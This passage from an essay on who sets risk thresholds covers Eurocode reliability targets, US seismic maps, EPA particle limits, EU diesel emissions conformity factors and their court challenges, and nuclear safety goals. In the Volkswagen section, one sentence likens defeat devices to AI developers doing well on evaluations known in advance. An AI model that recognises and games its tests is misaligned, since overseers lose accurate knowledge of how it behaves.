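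Together, these choices have a large effect. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls designed under the rules of 20 countries. Values ranged from 2.9, for a composite slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in Britain. Those are different kinds of member, so the gap does not measure how much safer British buildings are. Most results for common uses matched the recommended values, but some fell below them, and Markova and colleagues wanted those cases analysed further.

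The 2002 edition lets countries choose factors and combination rules, but not β itself. Targets for β appear in an advisory annex, which recommends at least 3.3 over 50 years for buildings that people seldom enter, such as barns, 3.8 for homes and offices, and 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls. The annex also recommends more independent checks where failure would have worse consequences. The designer of a barn may check their own calculations, a colleague should check those for an office block, and a separate organisation should check those for a grandstand.

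A second generation of Eurocodes is replacing the first. LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory, lists the amended EN 1990-1 as published on 18 March 2026. According to CEN/TC 250, the European committee in charge, countries have until 30 September 2027 to publish the new standards and until 30 March 2028 to withdraw the old ones. The new EN 1990 has five consequence classes instead of three, a separate part on existing structures, and an explicit requirement for robustness, meaning that a small accident should not bring down a whole building. Standards Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* lists fewer nationally determined parameters among the main changes.

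The new text also explicitly allows a National Annex to set reliability levels. It lists considerations for doing so, including the consequences of failure, the cost of reducing the risk, and "public aversion to failure", which laboratory tests cannot measure. Fewer scattered choices and a visible target should make the division between method and safety level clearer. A minister can understand a proposal to raise β from 3.8 to 4.3 much more easily than the joint effect of several factors and a combination rule.

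### Earthquakes and the 1% target

In American seismic design, one institution does the calculation and another sets the safety target. The US Geological Survey, a federal science agency, estimates how often shaking of a given strength will occur at each place. ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers, uses those estimates to map the shaking that buildings must withstand.

The older maps used the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007), whose authors included Hooper, Kimball and Kircher, explained that this would give every place the same chance of collapse only if each building failed at exactly the mapped shaking. In practice, some buildings collapse in weaker shaking and many survive stronger shaking. The risk of collapse therefore also depends on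 how often shaking well above the mapped level occurs, which differs greatly between places with the same mapped level.

The earthquake maps introduced in the 2010 edition of ASCE 7 target a 1% probability of collapse in 50 years. The calculation combines a hazard curve, which gives the frequency of each strength of shaking at a site, with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building collapses at each strength. In *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7*, Luco (2011) specifies a fragility curve in which a building has a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking, and the logarithm of the shaking that would cause collapse has a standard deviation of 0.6.

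The table shows a rough version of the calculation. The hazard figures in the second column are for an imaginary site, and the collapse figures come from the ASCE 7 fragility curve.

| Strongest shaking in 50 years | Chance of that shaking | Chance of collapse if it occurs | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half the mapped level | 12% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| About the mapped level | 3% | 10% | 0.30% |
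| About twice the mapped level | 0.8% | 45% | 0.36% |
| About four times the mapped level | 0.3% | 85% | 0.26% |

The contributions add up to 1%, so this site meets the target. More than half of the risk comes from shaking well above the mapped level. If the total had been 2%, the analysts would have raised the mapped shaking and repeated the sum, because a higher mapped level makes the assumed building stronger and shifts its fragility curve. Spillatura, Vamvatsikos and colleagues (2024) describe the same iterative method, but with a fine-grained integral instead of a sum over four rows.

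The new target, a 1% probability of collapse in 50 years, stayed close to past practice. At a site where shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, the old 2% map and the ASCE 7 fragility curve give a collapse probability of about 0.9% in 50 years. Where it is eight times as rare, the probability is about 1.0%. The new target hardly changed the level of safety at sites like these, and its main effect was to even out the differences elsewhere.

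That target is for ordinary buildings. ASCE 7 sorts structures into four risk categories: minor structures such as farm sheds (I), most homes and offices (II), structures whose failure would endanger many people (III), and those a city needs after a disaster, such as hospitals (IV). According to ideCAD, a maker of structural software, the tolerated chance of collapse at the mapped shaking is 10% in categories I and II and 2.5% in category IV.

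The 1% figure also does not hold everywhere. Near very active faults, mainly in California, the maps cap the shaking at a level based on a typical large earthquake on the nearest fault. In *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017) calculated the risk under the caps in the 2015 edition of the national recommended provisions. In the capped areas, where 11 to 12 million people live, the probability of collapse in 50 years was typically 2 to 3% and reached 9.5% in places. One argument for the caps, which date from 1997, was that they would change the existing requirements in coastal California less drastically.

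Luco and colleagues at the Geological Survey proposed replacing the caps with an openly higher target in the most hazardous areas, rising to about 3%. Their proposal would have raised the mapped shaking for short, stiff buildings from 1.5 g to 1.9 g in San Jose and lowered it from 2.0 g to 1.7 g in Los Angeles. Stewart, Luco and colleagues (2020) report in *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* that the 2020 provisions adopted neither this kind of approach nor another alternative to the caps. Californians may well prefer to accept more risk than pay for much stronger buildings, since safety costs more where the ground shakes harder. A 3% target would make that trade-off explicit, unlike a cap written in terms of fault behaviour.

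### Why a target cannot move to another model

Engineers call the failure probabilities in these codes "notional". According to BSI's edition of EN 1990, they do not necessarily represent actual failure rates, and are used to calibrate codes and compare structures. One reason is that the calculation leaves out human error, which significantly affects how often structures actually fail. A β of 3.8 describes a correctly designed and built beam, but many collapses begin with mistakes in design or construction.

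Another reason is that β depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. The National Bureau of Standards team calculated β for a single steel beam in bending. An early, simple method gave 3.97 when the engineers wrote the failure condition in terms of bending moment and 4.28 when they wrote it in terms of stress, although the two conditions are physically identical. A more advanced method gave 5.14. Taken literally, the lowest and highest values mean failure probabilities of about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 7 million for the same beam.

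The choice of probability distribution has a similar effect. The beam with a mean strength of 207 met a target of 3.8 when strength and load both followed normal distributions. Suppose a committee decides that lognormal distributions, which are skewed towards high values, fit better, and keeps the means and standard deviations the same. The same beam now has a β of about 3.4. The committee can keep its target of 3.8, in which case engineers must raise the mean strength to about 225 and every new building costs more, or it can lower the target to 3.4 and keep the same beams.

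This is a practical problem for the Eurocodes. BSI's edition notes that the analysts behind the targets used normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", though extreme value distributions would have been more appropriate. A country that switched to the better distributions but kept the target of 3.8 would change its level of safety, perhaps without meaning to. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of researchers, therefore ties the target to the distributions. *Reliability*, part of its model code, specifies that engineers should normally calculate failure probabilities with standardised distributions.

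The earthquake target has the same limitation, because the 1% depends on one generic fragility curve for buildings nationwide. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) reports that the maps may not be cautious enough where the tectonic setting differs greatly from the one behind that curve. A building there could comply with the 1% target and still have a greater than 1% chance of collapse.

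Engineers can improve a model without reopening the agreement on a threshold when the threshold refers to something outside the model, such as deaths per year. This works less well when the committee obtained the threshold by running the model on existing buildings, because the model's errors also affect the threshold. Each major revision of the model requires a new calibration, and someone has to decide whether to keep the old number or change it so that the code still requires buildings like the existing ones.

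Targets can come from cost-benefit analysis instead of past practice. JCSS's *Target Reliability* derives its values this way, much as Dutch planners have done for flood defences, and recommends different targets depending on how much extra safety costs and how bad a failure would be. This gives reasons for the targets, but they still depend on the assumed costs and on the same standardised probabilities.

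### Is a private committee a public authority?

NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood's later account of the 1980 project, acknowledges that people who write structural codes have to answer "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society. It lists three ways to set a target: examining designs that have proved acceptable, professional consensus, and a decision by legislators or regulators. American building codes have relied mostly on the first two.

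In 1980, the committee for the A58 standard, which became ASCE 7, consisted of researchers, building-code groups, industry, professional organisations and trade associations. It worked by consensus, with public review and a ballot, and people affected by a proposal could comment before it took effect. The resulting load rules became part of the International Building Code, a model code that another private body publishes. They become law when a state or city adopts that code. Germany has similarly introduced the Eurocodes as technical regulations, according to its building authority, DIBt.

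Formally, a public body sets the threshold. A legislature can reject, amend or delay a code, and voters can hold the legislature responsible. Legislators also have good reason to rely on people who understand buildings, and a committee that includes rival industries is harder to capture than one run by a single firm. According to NIST's account, the 1980 project succeeded partly because engineers saw the laboratory as representing the whole profession and no special interest.

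Adopting a code is a weak form of choice. Legislators vote on hundreds of pages of loads, maps and formulas in which the level of safety is hard to find, and they usually have no practical alternative. The buildings' future occupants are a diffuse group with little reason to follow a standards ballot, while builders and material suppliers have plenty. Even the 1980 team, which was careful not to impose a level of safety, left the final choice of β to the committees that write the specifications for steel, concrete and timber, because they knew how each material performs. That expertise qualified the committees to estimate β, but not to choose it.

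Europe more explicitly reserves the decision for governments, but its practice differs less than the wording suggests. Formichi says national authorities are responsible for the target, but also describes the new guidance as helping national standards bodies set it. In Britain that body is BSI, which drafts the National Annex through its own committees and consults the public before publishing it.

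A private committee's threshold binds the public once it becomes law, but it is a public decision only to the extent that the body adopting it knew the number and could have chosen another. The technical obstacles to choosing a different number are small. Luco and colleagues calculated, for 34 American locations, how the shaking that buildings must be designed to withstand would fall as the tolerated probability of collapse rose. A state legislature could use such calculations, with an estimate of building costs, to choose its own target. Under the 2015 maps, a state that adopted the 1% target also accepted much higher risks beside the San Andreas Fault, even if its legislators didn't know about them.

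## When does an emissions test become a change to the emissions limit?

The design of an emissions test can loosen or tighten a limit while the number in the law stays the same. Officials can enforce a limit only by testing, and whoever designs the test decides where and when to measure, how long to average the results, and what to do about instrument errors. The limit therefore depends on technical decisions, even though it looks easier to separate from its model than the reliability target in a structural code. A limit of 80 milligrams of gas per kilometre refers to something that comes out of an exhaust pipe, whereas a β of 3.8 has a meaning only within the calculation behind it.

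### Who sets American air quality standards?

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national standards for six common air pollutants. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) explains that primary standards protect public health and secondary standards protect public welfare. The Act divides the work much as the Red Book later recommended. EPA staff review the research on a pollutant, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of seven outside members, checks their review and recommends whether to change the standard. The Administrator, the political appointee who runs the agency, then decides and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

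The advisers assess the science and also recommend limits. In 2022, most of the committee recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) for fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. A minority preferred 10 to 11 µg/m³. Both groups had read the same studies, so at least part of their disagreement was probably about how much weight to give uncertain evidence of harm at low concentrations. The Administrator can choose a number outside both ranges, but few Administrators would want to defend that choice in court.

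The Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator to choose standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". This is fairly clear for a pollutant with a known safe level, since the Administrator can set the limit somewhat below it. Researchers have not found such a level for fine particles, so any limit above zero leaves some risk, and the Act doesn't specify how much is acceptable. In 1999 a federal appeals court concluded that this language, as the EPA read it, unconstitutionally "delegated legislative power to the Administrator", in the U.S. Supreme Court's words.

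The Supreme Court disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no stricter than necessary, and held that this gave the Administrator enough guidance. It also held that the Administrator may not consider cost when setting these standards. Sunstein's *Regulating Risks after ATA* (2001) agrees with the Court on both points but notes that the decision left many questions open.

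The Administrator may not consider cost, which the Red Book treated as a normal part of risk management. Resources' *Clean Air* asked how disproportionate a burden Americans were willing to bear for this principle. It is also hard to explain why the limit should be 9 rather than 8 if no level is harmless and cost does not count. The rule is easier to defend as a division of labour in which Congress decided that health comes first, the Administrator decides what health requires, and the states can consider cost when they choose how to clean up the air.

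The limit on fine particles shows how much depends on who the EPA Administrator is. In 2020, one Administrator kept the annual standard at 12 µg/m³, and in 2024 the next lowered it to 9. New studies had appeared in the meantime, but few people think the first Administrator would have made the same decision. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), industry groups argued that an Administrator had no authority to reconsider a predecessor's decision in this way. Utility Dive reported that 24 Republican state attorneys general also sued, and that in November 2025 the EPA, by then under the Trump administration, asked the court to strike down its own rule, partly on the grounds that it had failed to consider cost.

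The federal appeals court in Washington rejected all of these arguments on 26 June 2026, which left the limit of 9 µg/m³ in force. The EPA can still change the limit through a new rulemaking. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the ruling may make this easier, because it allows the agency to reopen a standard early without the thorough review that the Act requires every five years.

The legal standard also includes the measurement method. For fine particles, the EPA compares the limit with the average of three annual means. A town with readings of 7, 9 and 11 µg/m³ over three years averages 9 and complies, but it would fail if the worst year counted. The Administrator sets the averaging rule and the limit together through the same public procedure, and opponents can challenge both in the same court. In European car regulation, by contrast, one body set the limit and another designed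 the test.

### Eighty milligrams on the road

In 2007, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a limit of 80 mg/km for diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The limit is part of the Euro 6 standards and applied to new models from September 2014. The legislature left the test procedures to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and required it to revise them if they no longer reflected emissions in real driving. When revising them, the Commission could supplement the law and amend its "non-essential elements", but not the essential ones.

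The original test ran a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. Diesel cars emitted much less there than on the road. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports that cars built to an earlier limit of 500 mg/km emitted about twice that much in real driving, while the first Euro 6 cars typically emitted three to seven times their limit of 80 mg/km. On these figures, the legal limit fell by 84%, but actual emissions fell only from about 1,000 mg/km to between 240 and 560 mg/km.

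The Commission responded with a road test, in which a car carries portable instruments that analyse its exhaust. A car passes if its emissions are no higher than the legal limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". With a factor of 1, the highest permitted reading would be 80 mg/km.

The Commission first proposed a temporary factor of 1.6 and a final one of 1.2. In October 2015, a committee of national representatives raised them to 2.1 and 1.5, which allowed 168 mg/km at first and 120 mg/km later. Only the Netherlands voted for stricter limits, according to *Legality of the Conformity Factors in the RDE tests* (Andrews and Taddei, 2015). Andrews and Taddei, lawyers at the environmental group ClientEarth, wanted the European Parliament to veto the measure. The day before the committee voted, Parliament had called for a factor that reflected only the tolerances of the measuring procedure,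 but in February 2016 it narrowly declined to use its veto.

In the recitals to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), the European Commission explains the two steps as a way to let manufacturers "gradually adapt". It cites the uncertainty of portable instruments only for the second step, so it did not present the temporary factor of 2.1 as an allowance for measurement error, though people often describe it as one. Andrews and Taddei argue that the Commission based the temporary factor on what new diesels would probably be emitting anyway just before the rule took effect, so that manufacturers would have to do very little to meet it.

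### How much of the factor was instrument error?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, had estimated the error four weeks before the committee's vote. The JRC's *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* (2015) estimated that portable instruments add at most 30% to the uncertainty of a laboratory test, or about 25 mg/km at the Euro 6 limit. Roughly 7 percentage points came from the basic accuracy of the instruments, up to 3 from signals that were misaligned in time, and up to 20 from drift, a shift in an analyser's zero point during a trip.

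The temporary factor allowed 88 mg/km more than the legal limit. Instrument error could account for at most 25 mg/km of that, so at least 63 mg/km, or more than 70%, was a concession to manufacturers. The car industry's worst-case estimate would have supported a factor of 1.9, or a total of 152 mg/km, which leaves 16 mg/km of the excess unexplained.

The final factor of 1.5 is harder to judge. It allowed 40 mg/km above the limit, 15 more than the JRC's estimate. But Giechaskiel and colleagues, who worked at the JRC and elsewhere in the Commission, explain that the early estimate covered engines only up to three litres and assumed that drift builds up steadily. They regard 1.5 as a cautious figure that also covered larger engines and worse drift.

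Their later calculation shows how much depends on the assumption about drift. They first combined the errors in exhaust flow (about 10.4%), gas concentration (3.6%) and distance (4%), which they treated as independent:

√(10.4² + 3.6² + 4²) ≈ 11.7%

They then added 3% for the timing of the signals and subtracted 3% for the error already present in laboratory tests. At the limit of 80 mg/km, the result is about 9.4 mg/km. Finally, they added the drift in the zero point, which the rules allowed to move by 5 parts per million during a test. Technicians checked it only before and after the test, so nobody knew when it had moved. If the drift built up gradually, it added at most 10 mg/km, and the total margin was 24% of the limit. If it all happened at the start, it could add as much as 25 mg/km in the worst cases, and the margin was 43%.

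The Commission adopted the higher figure, and the final factor became 1.43. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) then tested portable instruments from four large manufacturers, checking the zero point every 10 to 20 minutes. Its *Real Driving Emissions* (2020) reports that the worst case behind the 43% margin did not occur, and proposes 32% instead. A year later, the JRC lowered its estimate to 23%, according to DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021).

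| JRC estimate | Margin for instrument error | Factor adopted afterwards | Highest reading allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | up to 30% | 2.1, then 1.5 | 168, then 120 mg/km |
| 2018 | 24% to 43% | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| 2020 | 32% | no change | 114 mg/km |
| 2021 | 23% | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

A revised standard, Euro 6e, introduced the factor of 1.10 for new models from September 2023 and for all new cars a year later. DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* says that the new values are in line with the JRC's 2021 report and are now called error margins in the law. But the new 10% margin for nitrogen oxides is less than half of the 23% that DieselNet had reported earlier. The Commission may have used a different calculation of the error or decided that manufacturers should bear more of it.

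### Who should bear the error?

Even an accurate estimate of the instrument error does not determine the factor, because an instrument can read too low as well as too high. Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to 25 mg/km in either direction. The table shows the consequences of three possible pass marks.

| Highest reading allowed | A car is sure to pass if it emits | A car is sure to fail if it emits |
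|---|---|---|
| 55 mg/km | 30 or less | more than 80 |
| 80 mg/km | 55 or less | more than 105 |
| 105 mg/km | 80 or less | more than 130 |

The first pass mark fails every car over the legal limit, but also some clean cars. The third passes every clean car, but also some that emit well over 100 mg/km. The second splits the risk evenly between these two errors. The choice depends on whether it is worse to fail a clean car or pass a dirty one. Better instruments would make that choice matter less, but would not remove it.

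Andrews and Taddei quote a September 2015 note in which Commission officials concluded that if manufacturers and regulators bore similar risks, the limits "should not be adjusted due to the higher measurement uncertainties". The officials considered a margin necessary only "if for political reasons the manufacturer's risk should be minimised". Andrews and Taddei conclude that any factor above 1 was a political decision, and therefore unlawful. This is a little too strong, since every pass mark, including a factor of 1, divides the risk between manufacturers and regulators. But the note does show that the choice was not purely technical.

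The JRC's 2015 presentation also identified a source of error that would have justified a lower factor. A single trip covers only some driving conditions, so a dirty car might pass because its trip missed the conditions in which it pollutes most. Giechaskiel and colleagues left this error out of the margin and considered only drift that makes emissions look too high, because they wanted to be sure that no test would exceed the limit through instrument error alone. Their calculation therefore depends on a decision about which mistake to avoid, as does an extrapolation from high doses to low ones.

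### Paris, Brussels and Madrid go to court

The three cities asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors. They had already restricted traffic to reduce pollution, and argued that the Commission had no power to adopt values less demanding than the Euro 6 limit.

The Commission replied that it had changed only the method of checking. Michal Bobek, an adviser to the EU's highest court, sets out this defence in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*. The 2007 law did not specify how to verify emissions, and the laboratory test remained in force. The Commission argued that the road test could not have weakened anything, since a car now had to pass both tests.

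The Commission was right that a ceiling of 168 mg/km was a large improvement on previous practice. In its data on 36 Euro 6 diesels, median emissions on the road were about 320 mg/km, four times the limit. The cities were instead comparing the new ceiling with the law, which required cars to meet 80 mg/km in real driving.

The General Court of the European Union used the law as its baseline. It held that the limit was an essential element, which the Commission could not amend by applying "correction coefficients" (*Press Release No 198/18*, 2018). The court accepted for the sake of argument that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but considered this one so large that nobody could tell from the test whether a car met the standard. For example, a car measured at 150 mg/km would pass under the temporary factor. Even if the instrument had overstated its emissions by up to 25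 mg/km, the car would still be emitting at least 125 mg/km.

The court annulled the factors but left the rest of the test procedure in place. To avoid a legal gap, it kept the factors in effect for up to 12 months after any appeal failed. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Bobek advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeals, and Courthouse News quotes his view that the Commission was "expressly tolerating emissions above the limits decided by the EU legislature".

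In January 2022, the Court of Justice set the judgment aside without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) explains that the cities had no standing to sue, because the rules on approving new cars did not stop them from restricting local traffic, including by banning cars that complied with Euro 6.

Very few people can therefore challenge a test procedure directly. Bobek had warned that the Commission often negotiates such rules with the industry they cover. If only that industry can sue, the Commission has a reason to write rules the industry likes, an arrangement he called "constitutionally unhealthy". Governments can also sue, but nearly all of them had voted for the higher factors. Bobek also doubted that cities could easily use the power they had kept, since without a reliable European standard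 each would have to invent and defend its own criteria for clean cars.

The Commission responded to the General Court's judgment in 2019, while the appeals were pending, by asking Parliament and the Council to put the factors into legislation themselves. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* proposed that the Commission could afterwards only lower them, as instruments improved. The 2022 ruling made the original factors valid again, which removed the immediate legal need for this law.

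The proposal was nonetheless a sensible way to divide the work. The legislature would openly decide how much extra pollution to tolerate and for how long, and technical staff could reduce the margin without another vote. The legislature could have adopted the same 168 mg/km, perhaps for the good reason that manufacturers needed time to redesign their engines. Voters would then have known that the limit was temporarily 168 mg/km and who was responsible for it.

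### When the limit stands and the car cheats

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions standards, and the company later admitted to installing a "defeat device" in diesel cars around the world. According to Bobek, the device turned on the full emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test and switched them off on the road. The legal limit had not changed and the cars passed the official test, but the result showed almost nothing about how much they polluted in normal driving.

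A fixed test makes this kind of cheating easier. Regulators want every car to follow the same sequence of speeds so that they can compare the results, but software can recognise a sequence that never changes. Giechaskiel and colleagues also mention "thermal windows", which reduce the emissions controls at temperatures outside the range of the official test. Companies that evaluate their own AI models have a similar incentive to do well on tests they know in advance.

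European law already prohibited defeat devices. In 2020, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston confirmed that the ban covers a device that improves emissions control during approval tests, as Agence Europe's *Advocate general clarifies concept of a diesel engine defeat device* reported. But enforcing the ban depends on someone finding the device, and officials who test cars only in a laboratory see only how the software makes them behave there. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions in Volkswagen's cars by driving them with portable instruments on board. No regulator had asked the researchers to verify the cars' emissions.

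The Volkswagen case is a reason to let test designers act quickly, even though the conformity factor is a reason to limit what they may change. The Commission set up its working group on road testing in January 2011, but the limits on road emissions became binding only in September 2017. If every change to the test had required a new law, the process would have taken longer still and given manufacturers more notice.

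Treating the test conditions and the pass mark differently may satisfy both concerns. A technical body could vary the route, temperature or timing so that cars cannot detect the test, but only the legislature could permit readings that exceed the limit by more than a published allowance for instrument error.

This rule would not catch every hidden change, because test conditions also affect how strict a limit is. The road test covers temperatures from −7 °C to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, and the Commission excluded extreme driving so that nobody could deliberately drive a car to make it pass or fail. Each of these boundaries leaves out some real journeys. In the JRC's 2015 data, starting the laboratory test with a cold engine instead of a hot one changed the results by about 50% on average, which is more than its total estimate for instrument error. A technical body that no longer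 controlled the factor could therefore still make the limit much stricter or looser in practice by choosing the engine's starting temperature. It would need to publish how each change in test conditions affects the share of cars that pass, so that the legislature could object if the effect was large.

In its proposal for the next standard, Euro 7, the Commission tried to avoid the problem by basing the limits on road measurements from the beginning, so that road tests would no longer need a conformity factor. Parltrack (2023), a database of European Parliament documents, lists an amendment to delete the proposal's statement about this. Setting the limit and the way it is measured together, as the EPA does for air quality, makes it much harder to present a looser limit as a technical correction. But the legislature must then reconsider the limit whenever the test changes substantially, even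 if nobody has changed their mind about how much pollution to accept.

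## Who measures and who decides in nuclear power, aviation and food safety?

Nuclear power, aviation and food safety all separate the tasks of setting a risk threshold, estimating the risk and checking the estimate, but each field assigns these tasks to different bodies. American nuclear regulation is closest to the footbridge example because the regulator has published the most risk that a reactor should add for people living nearby.

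### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress did not define the term. For twenty years regulators could not have defined it numerically, because nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about possible accidents and designed plants to cope with them. A federal study supplied the first quantitative method in 1975.

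In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, then recommended numerical safety goals. Its 1980 trial proposal separated the setting of criteria, a "predominantly social and political task", from the technical work of estimating risk.

Some of the proposed criteria show why the committee called the task political. For example, it wanted to give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as nearly 4,000 deaths. No reactor test could show whether 1.2 was the right exponent, and the goals the NRC eventually adopted did not include it.

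The NRC held two workshops, published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in August 1986. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death that its neighbours already face. For prompt deaths, the comparison is with all other accidents, and it covers people within a mile of the plant. For cancer deaths, it is with all other causes of cancer, and it covers people within 10 miles. With background risks of about 5 in 10,000 a year for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancers, the goals are:

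0.1% × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year

0.1% × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year

The commissioners, who were presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate, chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about living there. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The choice depends on a view of how much risk neighbours can reasonably be asked to accept.

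The goals limit the risk to each person regardless of how many people live nearby, so a reactor beside a city has the same goals as one in a desert. They cover only deaths. The Chernobyl accident had shown that land contamination could be a major harm, and the NRC staff considered a goal for it. They advised against one in 2000, partly because the models for estimating contamination were too weak. The limits of the technical models therefore affected which harms the public goals covered.

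### From a neighbour's risk to a generator's reliability

An engineer cannot directly compare an emergency generator with a goal of 1 in 2 million. Probabilistic risk assessment provides the link. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that all its emergency generators then fail 1 time in 500, and that the crew fails to restore power in time in 1 of 10 such cases. The yearly frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

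1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to find the total frequency of core damage. They then estimate how often the containment building would fail to hold the radioactive material and how many people outside would die.

The NRC uses simpler targets for the earlier steps in this chain. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, which reaches the neighbours before they can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. A plant that just meets the second target also meets the goal for prompt deaths if an average neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is no more than 5%, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million.

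A derived target can end up much stricter or looser than the goal behind it. The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should have a chance of less than 1 in a million a year, but it didn't define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition for several years. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commissioners let them stop. The Advisory Committee had already proposed a rule that a derived target should not be so cautious that it amounts to a new policy. The first conformity factor for diesel cars broke a similar rule by being too lenient.

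According to the NRC history, the commissioners decided in 1990 that the risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. An American operator gets a licence by complying with detailed rules on design and operation, although Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes the core-damage figure as something operators must demonstrate. The NRC uses the safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough, and whether an improvement to existing plants would increase safety enough to justify considering its cost. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that this indirect use is unusual because companies in most industries compare each risk estimate with the threshold.

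The commissioners had good reasons for caution. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, and later that it was only twice as likely. If a licence had depended on such a number, the outcome could have depended on the analysts' assumptions.

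The NRC has since given these estimates a larger role. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53, an optional licensing route that took effect on 29 April 2026 and suits designs very different from today's water-cooled reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that applicants propose both the measures of risk and the objectives. The rule sets no numerical objectives itself, but under eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, the analysis must meet risk objectives "that are acceptable to" the NRC.

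This is close to the UN's approach to self-driving cars, with the same advantage and drawback. A single measure would not suit every design, because core damage means little for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But two applicants may now use different measures, which makes their plants harder to compare. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance had urged the NRC and the industry to develop the measures together in public workshops.

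Another change, proposed by the NRC in July 2026, would let operators revise some of their methods of analysis without NRC review if they run an acceptable programme for validating their models. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* says this would enable "licensee-led evaluations". Operators would also take over some of the checking that the NRC does now.

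### Britain's three regions of risk

British regulators set two thresholds and negotiate over risks that fall between them. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear plants, published a document on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates them, provides the 1992 revision, which explains the reasoning to the public in plain language.

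HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* summarises the scheme as three regions. According to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, this means the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

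Suppose that 2,000 people live near a plant and each has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. A new cooling system would halve that risk for the plant's remaining 40 years, which would prevent 0.4 deaths on average:

2,000 × 40 × 1/200,000 = 0.4

If the analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. The operator would have to install a £1 million system, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could probably refuse a £20 million one. Whether it could refuse a £4 million system depends on how far the cost must exceed the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate.

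The two American goals add up to 2.5 in a million, 40 times stricter than Britain's upper limit, but comparing the figures is misleading. A British plant may not exceed the limit and must usually do much better, while an American plant may miss the goals and keep its licence. Most practical safety decisions in Britain therefore concern what is reasonably practicable. Operators make their argument in a safety case, and the regulator judges each case individually, as Behrens and Özcan explain. This puts money where it prevents the most harm, but outsiders can see the two published limits much more easily than the judgements that determine how safe a particular plant is.

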